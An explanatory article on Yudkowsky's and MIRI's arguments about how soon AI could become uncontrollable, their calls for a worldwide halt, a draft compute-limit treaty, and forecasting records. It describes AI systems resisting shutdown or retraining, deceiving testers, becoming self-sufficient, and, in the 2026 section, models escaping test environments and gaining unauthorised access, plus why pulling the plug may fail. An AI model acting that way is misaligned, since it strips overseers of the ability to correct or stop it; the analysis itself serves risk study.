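# Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI on how soon AI could become uncontrollable

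## Who Yudkowsky and MIRI are, and what they have called for since 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued for more than twenty years that machines much smarter than people could escape human control. In 2000 he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Berkeley, California, nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its original aim was to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this was a mistake, and around 2003 MIRI began working on how to make such AI safe. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is its president, and Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023. Yudkowsky and MIRI's leaders hold that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause human extinction and that it could arrive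 soon, but they decline to predict the year.

Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that substantially surpasses humans in every kind of mental work, including science, strategy and persuasion. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines it more practically as AI that can outdo humanity in all "strategically relevant activities", including economic, scientific and military ones. An AI that outperformed every mathematician but could not plan a military campaign or run a company would not qualify.

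Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. This is hard with modern AI because engineers shape its behaviour through an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than writing it line by line. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the finished system will aim at. Loss of control is the point after which people can no longer correct, stop or shut down an AI system that acts against them.

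MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence someday, once people know how to do it safely. Its alarm therefore depends on how soon someone could build superintelligence compared with how soon someone could align it. Since 2023, Yudkowsky and his colleagues have said more about how long alignment will take than about when superintelligence could be built.

Yudkowsky and MIRI were already pessimistic before 2023. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard to.

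### The *Time* op-ed of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky did not sign. He explained in *Time* magazine on 29 March that he respected the signatories and thought a pause was better than none, but that he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

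Yudkowsky's complaint was largely that the letter's six months was too short. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. He thought making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it does not kill everyone, could very reasonably take at least half as long, or thirty years or more. This is a rough analogy, and the pace of AI research in general is weak evidence for the pace of one problem within it. But Yudkowsky also argued that progress would be slow because people in other sciences can fail and correct their mistakes, whereas a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to do so.

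He was much vaguer about the other duration. He wrote that the key thresholds might not be obvious, that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen when, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. If that is right, waiting for a clear sign of danger before stopping is a poor plan, because the sign may come too late or never.

He called instead for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips used to train the strongest AI systems. They would also track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms can get the same result with less computing power.

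The passage on countries outside the agreement drew most of the anger. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed one of them building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

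Some critics read this as a proposal to bomb Chinese data centres and gamble on nuclear war. Others, who read the wording more carefully, objected that attacking a state that hasn't signed a treaty is hard to describe as enforcing it. Another objection was that accepting a higher risk of nuclear war to avoid extinction can be rational for somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 99 percent, but may look insane to somebody who puts it below 20 percent. And a person whose estimate is far outside the range of other experts' estimates has some reason to distrust the drastic remedies that follow from it.

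Defenders answered that Yudkowsky was only describing candidly what it would mean to treat AI like nuclear proliferation. They pointed to Israel's airstrikes on an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and on a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a war. But both times a nuclear-armed state struck one without nuclear weapons, so the precedents are weakest for the case that most worried critics, a strike on a nuclear-armed state.

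Yudkowsky replied in notes added to a copy of the article on the forum LessWrong. He argued that law ultimately rests on force and that a writer who proposes a law should say so openly. He meant force used by states under rules known in advance, which anyone could avoid by complying. He rejected violence by individuals and denied having called for a nuclear first strike. His reply rules out the crudest readings of the article but doesn't resolve the disagreement about probabilities. Timing also matters, because a government that expects decades of warning can try inspections and sanctions first, while one that might miss the critical line altogether has less room to wait.

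### The change of strategy in 2024

MIRI (2025) told its donors that until about 2022 it had worked mainly on technical research meant to make superhuman AI possible without catastrophe. In January 2024 Bourgon announced that this research was no longer the priority. Soares had conceded in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI judged that the wider field had also made little progress relative to what the problem required, and that most researchers either worked on questions that did not address the central difficulty or assumed it away. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turned out more capable than some at MIRI had expected, which made it more plausible that someone could build world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

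Bourgon took part in one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums in 2023. In his written statement, he said that alignment was probably solvable but might need a research effort lasting generations, and that "time seems to be running short". He also told the senators that the AI systems of the time posed no existential threat.

MIRI's new strategy put policy first. It aimed to raise the chance that major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until the science had changed drastically and states could keep such systems out of the hands of malicious or careless people. Communications came second, in support of the policy aim. Research continued at a lower priority, with less hope of success unless a halt gave it more time. A footnote to the announcement records one dissenting view inside MIRI, that its real advantage in the medium to long term lay in research and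 that regulators and laboratory leaders needed empirical arguments more than public campaigning. Bourgon wrote that the policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

Public interest encouraged MIRI. Yudkowsky's op-ed had been *Time*'s most-read page for a week. At the Senate forum Bourgon attended, then-majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the invited guests for their "p(doom)", slang for one's probability of catastrophe. Senators and their staff listened and took notes. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year.

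The announcement is also more specific about dates than most of what MIRI publishes. Bourgon explained that by "soon" he meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, might be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to be thirty or more. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6. Most predicted under ten, and one said 52. The gap between that median and the op-ed's thirty years for safety work explains the change of strategy fairly well, even allowing for wide error in both numbers.

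In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy that bluntly stated its aim of convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late". Advisers had urged MIRI to be more diplomatic, but its communications manager replied that plenty of groups already offered a watered-down message, and that ordinary political bargaining would weaken strong legislation into a useless compromise. The strategy also made a smaller request, that governments and laboratories build an "off-switch" by preparing the controls over computing and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous development if they later decided to. It says MIRI chose not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because MIRI thinks nobody can demonstrate the abilities that worry it most until it is too late.

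### The book of September 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) took the case to general readers in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. They argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. The claim does not cover the AI systems now on sale, or a superintelligence built with quite different methods after a long scientific effort. It also gives no date, and the publisher's description offers only the loose range of "years or decades".

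Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening". His book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller, but reviewers were divided. The Wikipedia article on the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, records that Stephen Marche likened it to a Scientology manual in *The New York Times*, while David Shariatmadari of *The Guardian* found it clear but its conclusions hard to swallow. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book on its website, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* He doubted that AI's current course would lead to extinction, but allowed that this might be a failure of his imagination and thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. Some reviewers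 also disputed the book's reasoning about how fast AI would advance.

### What a halt would look like

In May 2025, MIRI's policy research group, the Technical Governance Team, compared four possible courses for the world. According to MIRI's *Summary* of that work, the team found only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, which was to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it for a long halt. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an example treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and forbid certain research, while people would keep access to existing, safe applications.

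The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is well below the frontier, since outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵. The low ceiling leaves a margin for better algorithms and for uncertainty about where the danger begins. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ may go ahead under monitoring, so that inspectors can see smaller experiments before they grow. A separate ceiling of 10²³ applies to further training of an existing model, because developers can add a good deal of ability that way.

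So that compliance can be checked, the draft would require any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, to be in a monitored facility. So low a threshold is useful because sixteen of these chips, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would need about two years at full speed to reach the banned amount of computation, though only about a week to reach the monitored range.

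Fixed limits on computing become less effective over time, however. A December 2025 post on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* suggests that the computing needed to match an existing level of ability may fall as much as sixtyfold in a year. At that rate, a run of less than 2 × 10²² operations could do next year what takes 10²⁴ now. The treaty therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to police. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work, but cited past arms control agreements as models. Scher and his co-authors thought their scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but less so as AI methods advanced, and they saw no political will for it yet.

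The team also addressed the old problem of states that do not join the agreement. In a post of 24 November 2025, it compared the agreement to a defensive military coalition. The comparison is calmer than the 2023 passage on airstrikes, but it raises the same question of what members may do to a country that never joined.

### MIRI's demands in autumn 2026

By the book's first anniversary, more people were calling, as MIRI had, for limits on AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI firms signed a petition in July 2026 for a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders later proposed a ban on superintelligent models. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In September, Fortune (2026) mentioned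 those incidents in its coverage of the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused both companies of caring more about the AI race than about safety.

MIRI has continued to ask for something stricter than pacing. In May, MIRI (2026) again presented its treaty, arguing that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In the autumn, Aaron Scher, the treaty's first-named author, wrote a policy statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. It begins by contrasting MIRI's two decades of warnings with the policy world's very recent discovery of the danger. By the reasoning of the 2023 op-ed, a slowdown, like the six-month pause, would give far less time than alignment may need.

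Other MIRI material from the same months addresses standard objections, including the claim that China would never agree. A memo updated on 13 October collects Chinese statements since 2017 in favour of global AI governance. These statements show a willingness to talk but not to accept inspectors. In November MIRI also took its case to the public with an advertising campaign. A forum user, rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomed the campaign but complained that its film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone.

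In another memo, MIRI responds to the suggestion that a company or government could simply shut down a rogue AI agent. MIRI argues that agents will likely soon become self-sufficient and able to operate outside human control, and that it would then no longer be possible to shut them down.

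## Why they think lethal capability could come soon and suddenly

MIRI's warning about shutdown rests on a longer argument. Some of its steps concern how soon an AI able to defeat humanity could exist and how much warning people would get. Others concern why people would be unlikely to survive such an AI. Yudkowsky and his colleagues do not offer the argument as a proof. According to *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, people who expect disaster from AI reached that view by weighing many separate pieces of evidence, and a list of premises mainly helps others say which one they doubt. The four steps below are meant to serve the same purpose.

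### Step 1 (timing): nothing stops progress at the human level

In *The Problem*, a long account of its position, MIRI argues that AI progress is unlikely to slow down as it nears the ability of the best human scientists. Such a slowdown might give people decades to study machines about as clever as themselves. MIRI's main historical example is the board game Go, where programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professional to never losing to the strongest within about a year. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, began with no knowledge of how to play well and no records of human games. Three days later it was better than any human player.

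Go is good evidence that a machine's ability need not level off at that of the best humans, but it is weaker evidence about general ability. The rules of Go never change, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from an exact result each time. Nobody can score a new drug or a military plan that easily. AlphaGo Zero also could do nothing except play Go. Go programs had been weak for decades before that one year, so the example does not help predict when a rapid climb will begin.

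MIRI also gives physical reasons to think that human brains are far from the limit of what is possible. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas evolution could not keep enlarging the human head without widening the birth canal and making it harder to walk upright. These comparisons are little help in judging how hard it is to find the right algorithms.

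MIRI also doubts that AI will ever pass through a stage that could fairly be called "human-level". It expects weaker systems to be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and stronger ones to fall well outside the human range. A government waiting for an AI roughly equal to a person may therefore never see one.

### Step 2 (timing): capability may jump

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that smooth progress in much of AI doesn't guarantee that people will see danger coming. Some causes change steadily but produce abrupt changes in their results once they pass a certain point, which is called a threshold effect.

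Their main example is the human brain. It has the same major parts as a chimpanzee's, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but it is three or four times larger. Humans have no extra part for engineering that explains why they reached the moon and chimpanzees didn't. The brains of human ancestors grew in small steps, but humans still became far more capable than chimpanzees, and quickly by evolutionary standards.

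AI models can grow by that much in far less time. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That thousandfold increase made the models far more useful but did not open a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people, which is evidence against the idea that size alone produces such a gap. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that it does. They say nobody knows what took humans over the threshold. It may have been language, abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to become good enough. So nobody can tell how far away a similar threshold is for AI. Reaching it might take a model a few times larger, or a new architecture and a decade of research.

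They also say that capability could jump even if the comparison with brains fails, because AI systems may help to build better AI systems. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described this loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

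In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the speed of AI self-improvement as an open quantitative question. He argued that it depends on the return on reinvestment, meaning how large the next improvement is when an AI's improved abilities are used to improve it again. He borrowed the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below one.

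Suppose an AI scores 100 on some scale of research ability, and the first round of work on it adds 10 points. The improved AI then contributes to the next round. Let *k* be each round's gain divided by the previous round's gain. Much depends on whether *k* is above or below one. If *k* is 0.9, the gains shrink from 10 to 9 to 8.1 and so on. If *k* is 1.1, they grow from 10 to 11 to 12.1 and so on.

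| Rounds completed | Score if *k* = 0.9 | Score if *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 127 | 133 |
| 10 | 165 | 259 |
| 20 | 188 | 673 |
| 50 | 199 | 11,739 |

In the first case the gains add up to less than 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 points, so the score never reaches 200, while in the second it grows without limit. Yet after three rounds the two scores are only six points apart, which a rough test of ability could easily miss. The example assumes *k* stays constant, but in practice it could fall as researchers use up the easy ideas.

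The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In the first man-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were delayed. Yudkowsky notes that if the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, rounds are slow when they need new chip factories and fast when a system improves through changes to its software or access to more existing computers.

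Fermi had calculated from theory which layer of uranium bricks would make his reactor critical, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky also warned that he was not arguing by analogy, so the reactor illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence that *k* for AI research is above one.

Yudkowsky set out three possibilities for self-improving AI. In a "fizzle", each further gain needs exponentially more computing power, as it does for many problems in computer science, and self-improvement soon stalls. In a "combustion", AI speeds up growth gradually, much as new technology has sped up the world economy. Yudkowsky associated this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected the economy to double every month to every year, which is extraordinarily fast but leaves people some chance to react. Yudkowsky argued for the third possibility, an "explosion", on the grounds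 that evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each advance in the human line. He also argued that humans could never use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, while an AI could do the equivalent.

In 2013 this was speculation about a machine far in the future. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) reported that by September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic planned to hand as much of their AI research as possible to AI within about two years, with people eventually only reading results and reports. These plans show that the companies are trying to use AI to improve AI, and some measurements suggest that it is already speeding up their research, but neither the plans nor the measurements settle whether *k* will exceed one.

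### Step 3 (timing and danger): developers grow modern AI and do not design it

Engineers choose the size of a model, the data it learns from and the score that training should improve. The automatic process described earlier determines the rest of how the model works. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the method, as saying that designing the learning algorithm was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". Even people who understood evolution well could not have used it to predict elephants.

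This means that nobody can tell from the plan for the next model what it will be able to do. Developers have to train it and then test it, and their tests find only the abilities somebody thought to look for. In their review of the year since the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model by March 2026. If that is a fair description, even a leading developer may not learn of a strategically important ability until the model is finished.

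MIRI adds that dangerous abilities tend to look unimpressive when they first appear. An early AI that tries to deceive its testers does it badly, and some observers conclude that all such behaviour is harmless. People can therefore overlook the danger even when warning signs appear in time.

The same ignorance is also a source of danger, because it means developers cannot set a model's aims directly. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* gives the example of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and post antisemitic remarks. The episode shows that an instruction can have effects very different from those its writers wanted. It is much weaker evidence about timing, because Grok surprised people by its conduct and not by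 its ability.

Better tools for looking inside models could weaken this step. MIRI accepts that interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers do, has made some real progress, but thinks it is far from revealing a model's goals or capabilities.

### Step 4 (danger, and the deadline): the first critical try

Developers can usually correct a new model when it misbehaves, even if they cannot predict what it will do. The fourth step, taken from the 2023 op-ed, is that they will not get this chance with the first AI able to defeat humanity. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) had already called the first time anyone runs such an AI the "first critical try". He claimed that people were not on course to solve alignment in time for that try, not that alignment is impossible in principle.

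He returned to the idea in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), using space probes as examples. NASA landed Viking 1 on Mars in 1976, and engineers could correct mistakes by sending it new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. That left them unable to send a correction, and they never regained contact. Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked and built up during eleven months of weightless flight, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced exactly.

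Yudkowsky thinks the gap between test and reality will be much wider for superintelligence. Developers can safely experiment only on AI that could not win a conflict with humanity, but they then have to rely on what they learned when they run AI that could. Someone who can be trusted with ten dollars may not be trustworthy with a billion, because ten dollars was never worth stealing. Similarly, good behaviour from a weak AI shows little about what it would do if it had a real chance of winning.

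Methods may also fail to carry over because much of today's training relies on people rating a model's answers. MIRI argues that this stops working when people cannot tell whether the plans or inventions a model proposes are good or only look good.

Critics including Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, who both work on AI risk, fairly object that researchers will learn from earlier, harmless failures. Yudkowsky replies that he never denied it. NASA also learned a great deal from earlier probes, he says, and Mars Observer would have failed sooner without those lessons. He asks whether people will have learned enough, and his examples don't settle that. They show that careful people sometimes fail at projects that allow one try, but Viking 1 landed and worked for six years before the fatal update. His best argument for pessimism is therefore that NASA's engineers understood the physics of their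 probes far better than anyone understands what goes on inside a large AI model.

If he is right, a reliable alignment method could save everyone, but only if developers have it and use it by the first critical try. Steps 2 and 3 make the problem worse because they mean a laboratory could cross the critical line without noticing, as Yudkowsky warned in 2023.

### What "uncontrollable" requires

MIRI's use of the word involves both a motive and a capability. An AI that persistently pursues some goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. This gives it a motive to resist people who try to switch it off or retrain it, even if it does not hate humans or fear death. The skill at getting round obstacles that makes an AI useful for long projects would apply to these people as well. This argument for danger would fail if developers could reliably build capable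 AI that accepts correction, which MIRI thinks they do not know how to do.

The capability is the self-sufficiency that MIRI predicts in its autumn memo, since people can shut down an AI only while it depends on machines they can find and switch off. Self-sufficiency is easier to reach than superintelligence. An agent that could keep itself running indefinitely without its owner's help could not be recalled, even if it had no prospect of defeating humanity, so people could lose control of some agents before anyone reaches the first critical try.

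Anthropic has worried about something similar. MIRI cites ASL-4, a risk level in the company's safety policy. Anthropic associates this level with thresholds such as an AI that can replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2024 that AI could reach ASL-4 between 2025 and 2028.

Even less capable AI systems may be hard to shut down by cutting their power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if the US government tried to stop an escaped AI this way, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. They might struggle to locate the hardware, and backup generators or batteries could keep it running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent grid disconnections. If the companies involved did not cooperate, officials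 would realistically have to go through the courts. These findings support MIRI's scepticism about a quick shutdown, but most of the obstacles are legal and practical ones that governments could reduce in advance, which is the purpose of MIRI's proposed "off-switch".

Preparation would help much less against superintelligence itself. MIRI suggests picturing, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, and so do about two centuries of thinking every week. It concedes that they would not invent things ten thousand times faster, since experiments take time, but it expects them to need fewer experiments and to choose technologies they could test quickly. It thinks humans would lose to them as surely as an eleventh-century army would lose to a modern one.

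### Which steps "it could be soon" needs

The conclusion that superintelligence could come soon depends on step 1 and the timing half of step 3. If AI does not stall near the human level, and nobody can tell in advance what the next models will be able to do, then nobody can safely rule out an early date. This conclusion is modest, because the same uncertainty means superintelligence could also come late. To show that an early date is likely, MIRI also needs evidence that present methods are getting close to superintelligence.

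The conclusion could hold without step 2, because steady progress might also reach superintelligence soon if it is fast enough. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their prediction of extinction does not depend on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent within days to months. They think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but it matters to them mainly because it would leave little time to react. Smooth growth may also leave little time. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare it to bacteria that double every hour, which take a day or two to become visible in a dish and only hours more to cover it.

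Step 4 has no bearing on when superintelligence will arrive, so a person could reject it and still expect superintelligence next year. But that person could also expect to correct a badly aligned system after switching it on, and so would have much less reason to demand a halt before anyone builds one.

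## Why they give no date, and what they say instead

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when they think superintelligence is most likely to arrive. They believe that nobody can forecast this well, and that people who wait for a reliable forecast will act too late.

### Easy calls and hard calls

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their book, divides predictions into easy calls, about how something will end, and hard calls, about exactly when or by what route. For example, a beginner who plays chess against a strong program will lose, but nobody can say on which move.

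Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly. In 1939 he wrote a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning the US government about nuclear weapons. He could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, though the government would have found that very useful. He did give a rough idea of timing, writing that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium looked achievable in the immediate future.

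Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, but hard to predict when somebody will build it. The comparison with Szilard supports their view of timing better than their confidence about extinction. Other physicists could check his reasoning by experiment, but nobody has a theory of machine intelligence that would let critics check the prediction of extinction in the same way.

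### The fire alarm essay

The refusal goes back at least to October 2017, when Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event before AGI itself would convince everyone it was close. He began with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. When students were alone, 75 percent responded, but only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

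Yudkowsky concluded that people in a group hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it too. He expected AI to produce many warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm, since people can always explain a milestone away. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, observers learned partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

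He also argued that a technology can feel distant until just before it arrives. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. (The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the figure as a thousand years, and both versions come from later recollections.) In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

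These examples are selective, because Yudkowsky picked technologies that arrived soon after the pessimistic remarks. He acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when the right answer was fifty years. The examples show that feeling a technology is far off is poor evidence that it is, but they give no reason to think AGI is near.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered. One answer was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading, where the best result was then 50 to 60 percent. Within months, a new method reached about 70 percent. Yudkowsky thought anyone who could say what AI would be unable to do in ten years should find the two-year question easy. He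 concluded that people can rarely predict the timing of big developments more than a year or two ahead.

The essay has held up less well on when people would feel free to say AGI might be ten years off. Yudkowsky guessed this would happen only very shortly before the end, once the signs had become blatant. People now say it routinely, so either the end is very near or he misjudged how willing they would be to talk about it. He was closer in predicting that disagreement would persist. He imagined sceptics in the last years pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and experts still disagree about how much time is left.

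### The essay against timelines

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10 percent by 2031 and 50 percent by 2052. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a model comparable to a human brain, and then when somebody could afford it.

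In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky compared this with a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted that around 2010 supercomputers would match it and strong AI would arrive. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that the date depends on three quantities:

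- how much computing power is available, which people can plot on a graph;
- how much researchers know about building minds, which is much harder to measure;
- how much computing power AGI would need at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

Even with a good estimate of the first, one cannot work out a date without the other two. In a comment under the essay, Carl Shulman replied that computing power still deserves the most attention because it has grown far more than the number of researchers and accounts for more of the progress.

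Yudkowsky called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his unspoken intuitions, and he thought that dwelling on dates was bad for people's mental health. He conceded that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". He advised adopting policies that would work with at most two years' warning.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger models would drive the AI boom, but says her date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. Yudkowsky was right that her date was too late, but his own technical guesses were mixed. For example, he did not expect much from "mixture of experts", a way of dividing a model into parts that handle different inputs, and many of the largest models now use it.

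### How forecasters have done

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to other people's forecasts. In 2021, the pooled forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was that the first "truly general AI" would arrive in 2049. That forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Such large revisions show that the early estimates were unreliable, and the 2033 estimate could be wrong too. According to Astral Codex Ten, more recent discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

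In their other example, superforecasters (people who consistently win forecasting tournaments) gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the same rules as human contestants (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). This single miss is weak evidence, since a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3 percent to many unrelated events should see about one in 43 of them happen.

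In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, made a broader comparison of forecasts, including his own, with eighteen months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, and by September it had scored 94 percent.

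Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic about the pace of progress. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have little effect on employment or GDP by now.

Todd's results support the claim that AI keeps surprising experts. They give less support to the claim that nobody can do better, because most of the errors were in the same direction and forecasters can correct for a consistent error. Todd says his own forecasts improved once he accepted that the faster trend since 2024 was continuing. However, most of his checks cover only a year or two, which is about as far ahead as Yudkowsky thought prediction could sometimes work. A forecaster could also predict every benchmark correctly without knowing how far the best score is from superintelligence.

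### What they do commit to

MIRI gives rough bounds in *The Problem*, which it last revised in December 2025. MIRI would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human in the next year or two, and "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. The nine-year median in MIRI's 2023 poll falls between these bounds. They conflict with a forecast of 2070, but few events in the next several years could contradict them.

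Yudkowsky has been more specific in two bets. He made the first in January 2017 with Bryan Caplan, an economist who considers his fears fanciful. Caplan (2017) sets out the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking about on the Earth's surface on that date. He explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist has to pay first so that the pessimist can spend the money before the world ends.

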